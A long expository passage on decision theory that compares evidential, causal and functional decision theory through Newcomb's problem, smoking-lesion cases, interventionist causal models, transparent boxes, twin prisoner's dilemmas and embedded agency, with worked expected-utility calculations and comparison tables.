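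Hitchcock takes up the proposal and extends it to agents who know something about the results of their own choices because they have crystal balls or can travel in time. A traveller who goes back to stop the fire at the library of Alexandria already knows that the books disappeared. She might infer that she will fail, or that she will succeed and then hide the books or bring them home with her. According to Stern, Hitchcock also defends "causal decision metatheory", the methodological thesis that anyone who considers a decision problem should use a causal model to make explicit what they assume about its causal structure and which question they are asking.

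### Whether a choice is an intervention

Meek and Glymour don't say whether agents should represent themselves as intervening. In Newcomb's problem, the agent seems to have good reason not to. The intervention variable is independent of the prediction, so if she were intervening, the predictor could predict her choice no better than chance. But she knows that the predictor is nearly always right about such choices, and she has no reason to think she is an exception.

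Stern says a two-boxer can answer that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of everything else in the model, and that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The agent should therefore set aside the possibility that she isn't intervening, however likely it is, and choose on the assumption that she is. On that assumption, her choice is no evidence about what the opaque box contains, so she takes both boxes.

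This answer changes what the two camps disagree about. The two-boxer now agrees with the one-boxer that the agent is almost certainly not intervening. They can have the same graph, including the intervention variable, and the same credence in every event it represents, but they disagree about which of those events is the agent's option. Stern accordingly describes the dispute as one about what it takes to make a genuine choice. That is a disagreement over the model only if the model includes a list of the agent's options.

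The lesion case brings out the same point for an agent who is unsure whether she is intervening. Suppose she has a credence of *q* that she is, and thinks that in that case she is equally likely to force either action. If she isn't intervening, the population figures apply. The probability that she has the lesion, given that she smokes, is then 0.9 − 0.4*q*, and the expected utilities conditional on each action are

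$$EU(\text{smoke}) = 109{,}000 + 392{,}000\,q \qquad EU(\text{refrain}) = 892{,}000 - 392{,}000\,q$$

When her credence *q* that she is intervening is 0.5, smoking is worth 305,000 and refraining 696,000. Smoking is worth more only if *q* is above about 0.9987. But the option "I intervene to smoke" is worth 501,000 whatever *q* is. The value of *q* doesn't determine which calculation she should use. Meek and Glymour advise agents who represent themselves as intervening or as not intervening, but she is unsure which she is doing.

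An agent may also make only a "soft" intervention, which influences a variable without cutting its links to its usual causes. Someone who resolves to smoke less makes a soft intervention if her smoking still depends partly on whether she has the lesion. Her smoking is then evidence of the lesion, though perhaps weaker evidence than the population figures suggest.

It is also unclear whether real choices ever meet the technical definition. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's makeup fully determines her choice, and the predictor makes occasional mistakes only because he can't read her makeup perfectly. Nothing else influences the choice, so the graph has no place for an intervention variable. She is still making a decision, and so is a robot whose program determines what it does. Schwarz thinks a decision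 theory shouldn't presuppose that the agent has the kind of free will that escapes causation, especially since many people study the subject to program artificial agents.

Even if interventions exist, they may be the wrong events to evaluate. In another of Schwarz's examples, random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles occasionally make her take one box. The fluctuations have nothing to do with her makeup or the prediction, so technically they are interventions. But she has no control over them, and they don't depend on what she believes and wants. It would be odd for her to assess one-boxing by how well things go when a fluctuation causes it.

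The two-boxer replies that only genuine choices count. This rules out the twitches, because the intervention must be the agent's own. Ruling out the robot, though, means denying that it chooses, which is much harder to accept. A programmer who has to decide what the robot should do with the boxes gets no help from being told that the robot has no genuine choice.

The added variable also creates a problem with zero probabilities. Meek and Glymour treat "not intervening" as the variable's actual value and the other values as hypothetical, so the agent's probability of intervening is zero and ordinary probabilities conditional on intervening are undefined. Stern concludes that this version has more in common with CDT, where agents suppose that they act differently from how they do, than with EDT. For the two theories to share the EDT formula in the strict sense, the agent must take seriously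 the possibility that she is intervening.

### Uncertainty about the chances

Another objection applies even if every choice is an intervention. The causal Markov condition is a plausible constraint on objective chances, but an agent who is unsure of those chances may have credences that violate it.

Stern gives an example with two meteorologists. You are certain that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai have no causal connection. One meteorologist puts the chance of each at 0.8, and the other puts the chance of each at 0.4. You know that one of them is right but have no idea which, so your credence in bad air is 0.6. Then you see rain in NewOrleans, which favours the meteorologist who said 0.8. Your credence in bad air should therefore rise to (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.4²) / 0.6, or two thirds.

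Schwarz puts a choice into the same structure. An agent divides her credence equally between two hypotheses about the chances. On one hypothesis, she has a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and a 90% chance of some good outcome. On the other, both chances are 10%. The intervention and the outcome are independent on each hypothesis, and she is certain that neither influences the other. But intervening to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis, and raises her credence in it from 0.5 to 0.9. Her credence in the good outcome, given that she intervenes, is

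$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

If she doesn't intervene to smoke, it is 0.18. An agent who follows the EDT formula would therefore intervene to smoke because of a correlation that she knows has no causal basis. Schwarz thinks this refutes the claim that causal and evidential theorists share a rule, because even conditioning on interventions doesn't always reproduce CDT's advice.

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, avoids the problem by adapting Lewis's version of CDT. The agent's dependency hypotheses are now causal models. In Schwarz's statement of the proposal, where *K* ranges over those models, the formula is

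$$EU(a) = \sum_{K} P(K) \sum_{o} P(o \mid do(a), K)\, U(o)$$

The agent gives each hypothesis the same weight she gave it before considering the action. In Schwarz's example, the good outcome then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both actions, so the misleading evidence no longer favors either one. But Stern acknowledges that this is no longer the EDT formula, so causal and evidential theorists don't share a rule.

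Schwarz suggested at first that this formula makes interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could have one causal model in which the opaque box is certainly full and another in which it is certainly empty. In each model, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more than taking one, even if she conditions on ordinary actions rather than interventions. The result is more or less the CDT that Lewis and Skyrms had proposed.

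Schwarz changed his mind after a conversation with Stern. In *IDT again*, he notes that causal modellers usually also assume a minimality condition, which forbids unnecessary arrows in a graph. If a model of Newcomb's problem treats the box as certainly empty, the arrow from the prediction to the box's contents makes no difference to any probability, so the model breaks the condition. Keeping to standard causal models therefore arguably requires a single model in which the contents remain uncertain. The agent's decision can then hardly count as an intervention, since she should expect the predictor to have foreseen it. Schwarz concludes that even Stern's 2017 theory would have her act on a mere correlation.

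In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to save the shared rule by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. His starting point is a short proof. Suppose that action *a* and outcome *o* are independent on every hypothesis the agent considers, and that every hypothesis gives *a* the same chance, *c*. If the agent gives hypothesis *i* the weight *w*ᵢ, then

$$P(a \mid o) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, P_i(a)\, P_i(o)}{\sum_i w_i\, P_i(o)} = \frac{c \sum_i w_i\, P_i(o)}{\sum_i w_i\, P_i(o)} = c$$

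The action and the outcome are therefore independent in her credences too. Intuitively, her action isn't evidence for one hypothesis over another if they all made it equally likely. In Schwarz's example, changing the chance of intervening to 50% on both hypotheses lowers the 0.82 to 0.5.

Stern considers two conditions that would secure this. Under "chance transparency", a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain how likely she is to take each option. He compares this to the idea in the philosophy of action that people know what they are about to do without observing themselves. Under "chance indifference", a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. This captures the idea that nothing already in place inclines the agent towards one of them.

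Transparency is the weaker demand, but it fails when the agent has foreknowledge. In Stern's example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Among underweight babies, those whose mothers smoked do better, because when the mother didn't smoke, the cause is often a genetic condition that is worse for the baby. The woman is deciding whether to start smoking, which she would find a little unpleasant.

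Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition, that a baby is underweight exactly if it has the condition or its mother smokes, and that each woman has a 50% chance of intervening to smoke. Out of 100 pregnancies, 50 women smoke and 50 don't, and 5 babies in each group have the condition. The oracle's news rules out the 45 babies of normal weight. Among the other 55, 10% of the smokers' babies and all of the non-smokers' babies have the condition. Intervening to smoke is therefore excellent news, although it can't change the baby's genes. Transparency doesn't help, because the woman can be certain of all these chances.

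Stern thinks indifference does help. The oracle's news raises the chance that she smokes from 50% to 50/55, or 91%, so under the indifference condition she no longer has a genuine choice. He proposes that she reason instead as if something independent of her choice were making the baby underweight. The probability of the condition is then 10% whether or not she smokes, so she has no reason to start.

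The conditions in Stern's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* are hard to meet. Upbringing, genes and personality all seem to incline people towards some options, and someone who has smoked for twenty years hardly has a 50% chance of refusing a cigarette. Stern grants that some readers will find the conditions too demanding. He accepts this because their complaint could become a new argument against CDT's advice. If the EDT formula gives that advice only on the assumption that nothing inclines people to act as they do, then someone who accepts the formula but rejects the assumption has a reason to doubt the advice.

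### Causal structure as a pattern of correlations

An evidential theorist can come close to CDT without an intervention variable, by putting herself into the model. Suppose she is choosing an action *x* in order to influence *y*, and her causal graph includes everything that feeds into her decision: what she has observed, what she wants and how she reasons. Call these inputs *z*. If her credences have all the independencies that the graph implies, then

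$$P(y \mid x, z) = P(y \mid do(x), z)$$

Once an agent has conditioned on the inputs, her action tells her nothing more about anything upstream of it, so conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same result. She can then leave the upstream part of the graph out of her calculation, which helps because that part contains her own thinking and is far too complicated to model.

In the lesion case, the relevant input is the craving, and the argument generalises the tickle defence. On this view, a causal graph matters for decisions only because it summarises which variables are independent given which others. An evidential theorist could ask why the world has these patterns of independence, but the answer wouldn't affect what she should do.

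EDT and CDT stop agreeing when an agent's choice is correlated with something it does not physically cause. If an exact copy of the agent faces the same decision, her choice is evidence about the copy's choice, even after she has conditioned on everything she has observed. Her choice is also evidence about another person's prediction if that person has reasoned accurately about what she will decide. An EDT agent would treat her decision as if it caused the copy's choice or the prediction, whereas a CDT agent would disregard the correlation.

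Critics object that correlations don't determine a causal graph. The graphs *A* → *B* → *C* and *A* ← *B* ← *C* imply the same independencies, just as both lesion stories fitted the same table. Defenders reply that the graphs imply different independencies once they include the agent's decision. A decision that influences *A* is evidence about *C* in the first graph but not in the second. Adding the intervention variable to the table distinguished the two lesion stories in the same way.

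Critics also object that the agent has to know which variables are the inputs to her decision, and that this is already causal knowledge. A defender can reply that no agent could decide anything without receiving its inputs, so a decision theory may take them as given. That reply is fair for observations, which the agent has in front of her, but less so for hidden influences, since she can't condition on the value of something she can't detect. If the lesion makes her reach for a cigarette in a way she can't detect by introspection, smoking remains evidence of the lesion, and she has no reason to ignore it. Defenders concede that this matters for the philosophical dispute, and claim only that EDT agents reason about causes in the usual way in ordinary cases.

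A smaller difficulty is that a sufficiently predictable agent may be certain, given her inputs, that she won't take some action. CDT can still evaluate that action, but EDT can't. The usual remedy is to suppose that she acts at random with some tiny probability, and then let that probability shrink towards zero.

### Choices that the past has settled

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment also makes the choice between EDT and CDT depend on what the agent believes about herself. On his account, she should use EDT if she assumes that facts her decision can't affect, such as the past and the laws of nature, already determine what she will do, and CDT if she assumes that they don't. If she is unsure, she should calculate both values for each action and average them, weighting each by how likely she thinks the corresponding case is.

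The argument for using EDT in some cases starts from a bet that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised. You are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. Let *P* be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world, together with the laws, makes it inevitable that you won't raise your arm. The payoffs are as follows:

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
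| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

On the usual version of CDT, yesterday's state of the world would have been the same whichever action you took. If *p* is your credence in *P*, raising your arm is worth 11*p* − 1 and not raising it is worth 11*p* − 10, so by this calculation you should raise it. But *P* is false if you raise your arm, so you lose a dollar, and true if you don't, so you win one. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should not raise it.

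Kment traces CDT's mistake to its treatment of fixed facts. On his view, when you deliberate, you should hold fixed everything that you are certain of and know you can't affect. Here that includes the fact that *P* is true if and only if you don't raise your arm, since this follows from the past and the laws. The usual version of CDT has you compare possibilities in which you raise your arm and *P* is still true, although you are certain that no such possibility is real. Kment calls this a form of wishful thinking.

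In Newcomb's problem, his account departs from CDT even when EDT gets little weight. The EDT calculation puts one-boxing ahead by 979,000, and the CDT calculation puts two-boxing ahead by 1,000. If EDT has weight *w* for both actions, and the agent trusts the predictor equally either way, one-boxing wins when 979,000*w* is greater than 1,000(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 1 in 980. An agent who even slightly suspects that the past determines her choice would therefore take one box.

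Schwarz argues that an agent whose makeup fully determines her choice is a problem for Meek and Glymour's account, because she has no intervention to condition on. Kment can tell her what to do, and because he takes no position on whether she is free, he doesn't have to say whether her choice is genuine. But he has to give up the usual form of the dominance argument for two-boxing, and few committed two-boxers will do that merely because the past may have determined their choice. His account makes the recommendation depend on a belief in the agent's world model, but it does so with a new rule that neither causal nor evidential theorists started from.

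### When deliberation removes the conflict

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, keeps the EDT formula and looks at what happens to the model while the agent is thinking. In Newcomb's problem, the formula puts one-boxing ahead only if

$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{one box}) - P(\text{full} \mid \text{both}) > 0.001$$

where 0.001 is a thousand dollars divided by a million. At the start of her deliberation, the gap between the two probabilities is large. The philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, expected it to close as she reflects, by the reasoning of the tickle defence. The predictor presumably relies on something that affects her beliefs and desires, and reflection tells her what these are. The gap is then zero, and EDT also recommends two-boxing.

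Skyrms found a flaw in this when he modelled the process step by step. In his model, the agent becomes more confident of taking whichever action currently has the higher expected utility, and the gap closes as she approaches certainty about what she will do. If she starts out undecided, the gap is large, so she leans towards taking one box. As she grows more confident, the gap narrows until it reaches 0.001, where the two actions have equal expected utility. She then has no reason to move either way, so she remains fairly sure, but never certain, that she will take one box.

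Huttegger replies that she has no reason to stop thinking just because the two actions have equal expected utility. Her choice and the contents of the box are still correlated, so she may learn something from further reflection. In his model, the gap continues to narrow at that point. When it falls below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher expected utility, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes, though she may lean towards one-boxing for a while first. The result doesn't depend on exact equations, as long as reflection keeps closing the gap and she keeps moving towards the better action.

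Lewis objected that an earlier form of this argument works only for fully rational agents, if rationality includes self-knowledge. He thought a decision theory should also advise people who don't know their own minds. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT is also demanding, since it requires the agent to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis.

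Huttegger accepts that the gap sometimes remains. An agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she could find out by reflection. She then expects something other than her beliefs, desires and standard of choice to influence what she does. Huttegger doesn't consider this irrational, but he says that she doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent, and he thinks EDT and CDT conflict only for people like her.

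With Newcomb's payoffs, that could include many people. The threshold is a gap of 0.001, which is equivalent to the 50.05% accuracy given earlier. The two theories give opposite advice to anyone who has finished deliberating and thinks a brain scan would still give the predictor an edge slightly larger than that.

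## The view that a decision theory says how to work out what each action would lead to

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who has settled on one set of credences can still use them in two ways. She can ask what the opaque box probably contains given that she takes it alone, or what it would contain if she were to take it alone. Some theorists think a decision theory's main job is to specify which question she should ask. Working out what each action would lead to is then part of the theory, and only the agent's beliefs come from outside it.

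The philosopher James Joyce gave this view its best-known statement. In *A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs*, a chapter of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), he concludes that CDT and EDT have essentially the same theory of value: "all value is news value". An action's news value is how good it would be to learn that one had taken it, and evidential theorists usually explain EDT in these terms. Joyce is a causal theorist, but he accepts this account of value. He thinks the two camps disagree about the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should evaluate her actions, meaning the beliefs she adopts when she supposes that she takes one of them.

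A supposition can be indicative or subjunctive. You might come home to find dinner on the table and assume that Ann cooked it. An indicative supposition keeps the fact that there is dinner, so if Ann didn't cook it, somebody else did. A subjunctive supposition may give up that fact, because if Ann hadn't cooked it, there might have been no dinner. Joyce's test for an indicative supposition is that it never forces you to revise anything you are certain of. On his account, evidential theorists suppose indicatively that they act, and causal theorists suppose it subjunctively.

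*P*ₐ stands for the agent's credences under the supposition that she takes action *a*. Kment points out that most decision theories fit the expected utility formula given at the start, with *P*ₐ(*o*) in place of *P*(*o* if *a*). *P*ₐ is defined only by its role in this formula, and decision theorists disagree about which probability function should play that role.

Joyce supported his claim with a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if she were maximising expected utility. EDT already had such a theorem, but CDT had no adequate one. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce proved one for an abstract theory whose two basic notions are probability and preference, each under a supposition. With some qualifications, the theorem is a foundation for both CDT and EDT. It leaves open how the agent should suppose, so it can't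 support one theory over the other.

The dispute is about which kind of supposition to use when choosing an action, though Joyce's word "epistemic" might suggest that it belongs to the theory of belief. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, argue that counterfactual supposition should be central to hypothesis testing as well as to CDT, so a scientist would need it even if she never had a practical decision to make. But knowing how to use both kinds doesn't tell her which to use when she has to act.

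### From a world model to a choice

Yudkowsky and Soares build on Joyce's idea in the procedure described at the start, in which an agent uses her world model, *M*, to derive a hypothetical for each action. The model can be a loose collection of beliefs, a full probability distribution or an approximation stored in a neural network.

They claim that, seen this way, EDT, CDT and FDT "differ only in two ways": how the agent should represent *M* and how she should construct the hypotheticals from it.

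| Theory | What the world model contains | How the agent builds a hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | A probability distribution | She conditions on the action |
| CDT | A probability distribution and a causal graph | She intervenes on the action |
| FDT | A probability distribution and a graph that also covers logical dependence | She intervenes on the output of her decision procedure |

If *x* is what the agent has observed, the EDT formula becomes

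$$EDT(P, x) = \arg\max_{a}\; E[U \mid x, a]$$

where "arg max" picks out the action that makes the expected utility largest. Yudkowsky and Soares give three readings of this formula, and they differ in how much work they assign to the theory.

A decision theory can constrain the agent's probabilities. For the student deciding whether to study, the 90% in her calculation must equal her credence that she passes given that she studies. She may have reached that figure in any way, including by a lucky guess.

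The formula can also be read as advice that the agent needs a probability distribution and should build each hypothetical by conditioning that distribution on the action. On this reading, the theory clearly includes a method for working out what each action would lead to.

Finally, a decision theory can be an algorithm. A machine could take *P* and *x* as input, compute the expected utility of every action and carry out the best one. It would do everything except form the beliefs in *P*.

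None of these readings covers forming beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the formula doesn't address how an agent arrives at a consistent *P*. This may be hard if she has beliefs about her own actions, because *P* must then assign probabilities to the output of the formula that uses it. They also leave aside how a CDT agent learns her causal graph. When they compare the theories, they give every agent an accurate model. An EDT agent who plays chess with a model of checkers may play badly, but this would reveal little about her decision-making skill.

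Everitt and colleagues observe that Savage's framework can reproduce evidential decision theory if it is given conditional probabilities, or causal decision theory if it is given probabilities under intervention. They suggest that one could therefore say instead that the specification of the environment must include whether the agent should act causally or evidentially. But that is an instruction to the agent, which would be odd to find in a description of two boxes and a predictor.

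### Supposing that a decision procedure has a different output

FDT is the clearest example of a theory that comes from changing how an agent works out what each action would lead to. It treats an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function that other things may also depend on. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, since buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

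A predictor who models an agent accurately is like the other calculator, because her forecast depends on the function the agent computes. A lesion does not compute anything about the agent's choice, so its link to smoking is more like the matching colours.

To represent this, an FDT agent's model needs variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, including her own decision procedure. Write *F*(*P*, *G*, *x*) for the variable that stands for her procedure's output when its inputs are her probabilities *P*, her graph *G* and her observations *x*. The formulas for CDT and FDT are then

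$$CDT(P, G, x) = \arg\max_{a}\; E[U \mid do(a), x]$$

$$FDT(P, G, x) = \arg\max_{a}\; E[U \mid do(F(P, G, x) = a)]$$

The FDT formula refers to itself, since the model contains a variable for a procedure that takes the model as input. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless. A 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to construct data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves, and the agent doesn't need to know the variable's value in advance.

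In Newcomb's problem, setting *F* to "take one box" changes both the agent's action and the prediction, so one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000, as in EDT. In the lesion case, changing *F* changes whether the agent smokes but not whether she has the lesion, so smoking is worth 501,000 and refraining 500,000, as in CDT. She therefore takes one box and smokes, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT recommends.

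The formulas also treat an observation *x* differently. A CDT agent conditions on it, whereas an FDT agent uses it only to determine which variable to intervene on. This matters in a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts a million in one box if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it, will leave behind the thousand in the other. EDT and CDT agents who see the million compare 1,001,000 for both boxes with 1,000,000 for one, and take both.

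An FDT agent asks what her procedure should output when she sees a full box. If the output is to take one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, and if it is missing, she can still take the thousand. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010. If the output is to take both, her expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. So she takes only the full box, although she can see that she would not lose the million by taking the thousand too.

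Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think the agent should take both boxes, but reply that agents who would do so almost always find the million missing. The two sides disagree over whether she should hold fixed what she sees. That is hard to describe as a dispute about what the world is like, because she can see what is in each box.

FDT gets its results by having an agent suppose things that are logically impossible. Logic determines a function's output for a given input, so supposing that the agent's procedure gives a different output is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning. Their formula avoids the problem by requiring a graph of logical dependence as an input, but nobody has yet explained how an agent could learn one.

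### Choosing what to condition on and what to intervene on

MacDermott and colleagues classify a wider range of these rules. For each ordinary variable in a causal graph, they add another variable for the mechanism behind it. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, which specifies an action for each observation she might make. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. They can then describe a decision theory by which variables the agent conditions on and which she intervenes on.

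One choice is whether to condition or intervene. Another is whether the agent evaluates actions given what she has observed (an "updateful" theory) or evaluates decision rules without conditioning on her observations (an "updateless" one). An agent who intervenes must also choose between a graph of physical causes and one that includes logical dependence.

A prisoner's dilemma between twins shows why the graph matters. Two agents with identical source code choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets a million dollars if both cooperate and a thousand if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Intervening on one agent's decision rule in a physical graph changes how her copy of the code compiles but leaves her twin's alone. In a logical graph, the same intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere,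 including in her twin.

The classification yields six theories:

| Theory | Calculation | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the action and observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on the action, condition on observations, physical graph | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervene on the action, condition on observations, logical graph | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
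| Updateless EDT | Condition on the decision rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervene on the decision rule, physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervene on the decision rule, logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

CDT and updateful FDT have the same formula and differ only in their graphs, as do updateless CDT and FDT. This is a problem for the view that decision theories differ only in their method of supposing. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept it, because they count the representation of *M* as part of a theory. But a theory that requires an arrow from the agent's decision rule to her twin's does not take its model entirely as given. Someone who agrees with Meek and Glymour could say that FDT and updateless CDT share a rule and differ over the model.

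That description doesn't fit the other comparisons, in which the agents differ in what they do with the model. A CDT agent and an updateless CDT agent can use the same physical graph, with the same probabilities and utilities, and still disagree about the transparent boxes. EDT and CDT agents can also share a graph and disagree about the version with an opaque box, since an EDT agent can use a causal graph even though she doesn't need it.

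### One model and a sequence of choices

Everitt and colleagues found that the instruction "condition on what you do" is ambiguous when an agent makes several choices in a row. An EDT agent could condition on her next action alone or on her whole policy, which specifies what she would do after every possible observation. Both versions use the same model of the environment.

Their example uses the parasite that makes its hosts want to pet kittens. Half of all agents are infected. An agent can first see a doctor, which removes any parasite but lowers her utility by 4. If she doesn't, she meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if she is infected and with certainty if she is healthy. Petting the kitten raises her utility by 1, and untreated infection lowers it by 10. Among agents who meet a kitten, 80% of the infected and 20% of the healthy pet it.

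Both kinds of EDT agent would leave a kitten alone, because petting it would be bad news. So they compare seeing the doctor, at −4, with skipping the doctor and not petting. Out of 100 agents who skip the doctor, 40 are infected and meet no kitten. The other 10 infected agents meet one, and 2 of those 10 don't pet it. All 50 healthy agents meet a kitten, and 40 of them don't pet it.

An agent who conditions only on her next action gives herself a 40% chance of being among those who fall ill without meeting a kitten. She has a 60% chance of meeting one, and 2 of the 42 agents who then don't pet it are infected. Her total is

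$$0.4 \times (-10) + 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{42} \times (-10) \approx -4.3$$

so she sees the doctor.

An agent who conditions on her whole policy counts only the agents whose actions all match it. These include the 42 who meet a kitten and don't pet it. In the model, agents who meet no kitten also make a second choice, which has no consequences. They are equally likely to choose either way, so 20 of the 40 match. Of the 62 who remain, 22 are infected, which gives a total of about −3.5, and she skips the doctor.

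Everitt and colleagues explain that this agent treats her resolve not to pet a kitten as evidence that she is healthy. But the arithmetic depends on the idle second choice. If agents who met no kitten had nothing left to choose, all 40 would match the policy. Then 42 of 82 would be infected, the total would be about −5.1, and she would see the doctor too. Conditioning on an action and conditioning on a policy are still different rules, but they conflict in this example because of a detail that doesn't affect anyone's health.

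CDT has only one version in this setting. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next action, because an intervention on a later action is no evidence about anything earlier. A CDT agent would pet a kitten if she met one. Skipping the doctor is then worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (⅙ × (−9) + ⅚ × 1) = −4.4, so she sees the doctor. The equivalence between the two interventions doesn't conflict with updateless CDT, because intervening on a policy here only sets a series of actions. Nothing in this environment depends on the agent's decision rule, whereas Newcomb's predictor does in MacDermott and colleagues' graph.

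Versions of CDT differ over what stays fixed when an agent supposes she acts otherwise. In Ahmed's bet on yesterday's state of the world, CDT recommended raising your arm because the usual account of counterfactuals keeps the past as it was and allows a small violation of the laws of nature. A rival account keeps the laws and lets the past differ slightly. The proposition you are betting on then varies with your action, so CDT recommends leaving your arm down and winning a dollar.

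Kment doesn't think that the rival account rescues CDT, because he can change the bet so that it depends on what the laws are, and CDT with that account then gives the wrong advice. But two causal theorists could have the same credences and payoffs in Ahmed's bet and still give opposite advice, because they have different ways of supposing that an action is performed. Their theory is incomplete until it includes a way of supposing, unless that is treated as a separate subject. Gallow treats it separately in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, attributing some of CDT's supposed problems to theories of subjunctive supposition.

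### Forecasts and suppositions

One objection to this view is that it turns a decision theory into a method of forecasting. If EDT and CDT are ways of working out what will be in the box, then evidence about boxes and predictors should show which is better, and the dispute between them is not specifically about choice.

The objection confuses a forecast of what will happen with a supposition about what would happen given an act. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent called Carl, who can follow his own reasoning and is therefore almost certain that he will take both boxes. If the predictor is 99% accurate, he should think the opaque box has about a 1% chance of being full. He forecasts that he will take both boxes and probably leave with $1,000. He also supposes that he takes one box, and calculates an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. He doesn't expect to take one box, and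 uses this supposition only for comparison with the $11,000 he calculates for taking both.

Carl can even agree with an EDT agent, Eve, about every conditional forecast. If he learned that he was going to take one box, he would become 99% confident that it was full, just as she would. He accepts that figure but doesn't use it to choose. More data about the predictor would improve both their forecasts without bringing them closer to agreeing on what to choose.

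An FDT agent's suppositions are even less like forecasts. Fiona, the FDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, is almost certain that she will take one box in Newcomb's problem, and 99% confident that it is full. She doesn't then switch to taking both, because in her hypothetical for taking both, her decision procedure has a different output, the predictor has probably foreseen it and the box is probably empty. With transparent boxes, this hypothetical gives the box a 99% chance of being empty even though she can see a million dollars inside it, which would be absurd as a forecast.

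The objection is more plausible for EDT. Eve's hypothetical for an action is the forecast she would make on learning that she had taken it, so she needs no method beyond the one she uses to update her beliefs. Evidential theorists can count this in her favour. They complain that Carl compares sums he has no reason to expect, because someone who takes one box should expect 990,000, not 10,000. Carl can reply that the 10,000 is what taking one box would be worth to him, given what the box probably contains, and not a description of people who take one box. CDT and EDT disagree about whether he should choose on the basis of such a figure, and a better forecasting record wouldn't settle that disagreement.

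Tying suppositions to forecasts also means that Eve's forecast of what she will do can replace her reasons for doing it, when it ought to follow from them. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, she leaves one-boxing out of her comparison and takes both. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's 1977 observation that an EDT agent with sufficiently extreme credences about her own actions might do anything, whatever else she knows. Carl's choice doesn't depend on how likely he thinks he is to take one box.

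### Causal surgery without a choice

Some people go further than Joyce and claim that any method of varying the elements of a world model is a decision theory. On this view, someone who intervenes on one of the model's variables (causal surgery) is using CDT, and someone who changes every computation identical to her own is using a relative of FDT.

This view leaves out how to choose between actions. An epidemiologist performs the same surgery on a causal model when she estimates how many people would get cancer if nobody smoked, and she may have no decision to make. Two people who do have a decision to make can also perform the same surgery but choose differently, if one maximises expected utility and the other follows Buchak's rule, which can value the £20 coin flip at 5 instead of 10.

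A decision theory therefore needs a rule for choosing as well as a way of supposing. The names "EDT", "CDT" and "FDT" identify only the way of supposing, because all three theories choose by maximising expected utility. A causal theorist who adopted Buchak's rule instead would have to specify both the rule and the way of supposing.

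## The view that a decision theory must find how outcomes depend on the choice

Every way of supposing described so far uses a model that already represents the agent's action. An EDT agent conditions on a variable for her action, and CDT and FDT agents intervene on a node in a graph they are given. Some theorists think this leaves out the hardest part of deciding. They argue that a description of the world doesn't show what would change if the agent chose differently, and that a decision theory should give her a way to work this out.

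Their complaint starts from a formula that looks harmless. To choose well is to find

$$\arg\max_{a}\; f(a)$$

where *f*(*a*) is the utility that results from action *a*. The formula assumes that outcomes are a function of actions, so that the agent can feed each available action into *f* and compare the results. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant question this assumption in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it is trying to influence.

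Demski and Garrabrant introduce two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pixels. If he knows the game, he can try out different inputs in his head and press the buttons that score highest. Emmy is "playing real life". Her world contains her, and the action she takes is one of the facts about that world. Since she takes only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to pick one that is better than the rest. In their terms, her environment is not "of type 'function'".

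An embedded agent like Emmy is also smaller than her world, so it may contain copies of her. If two robots have the same source code and the same experiences, it isn't obvious whether one of them should think her choice controls both bodies or only her own.

### Newcomb's problem as a short program

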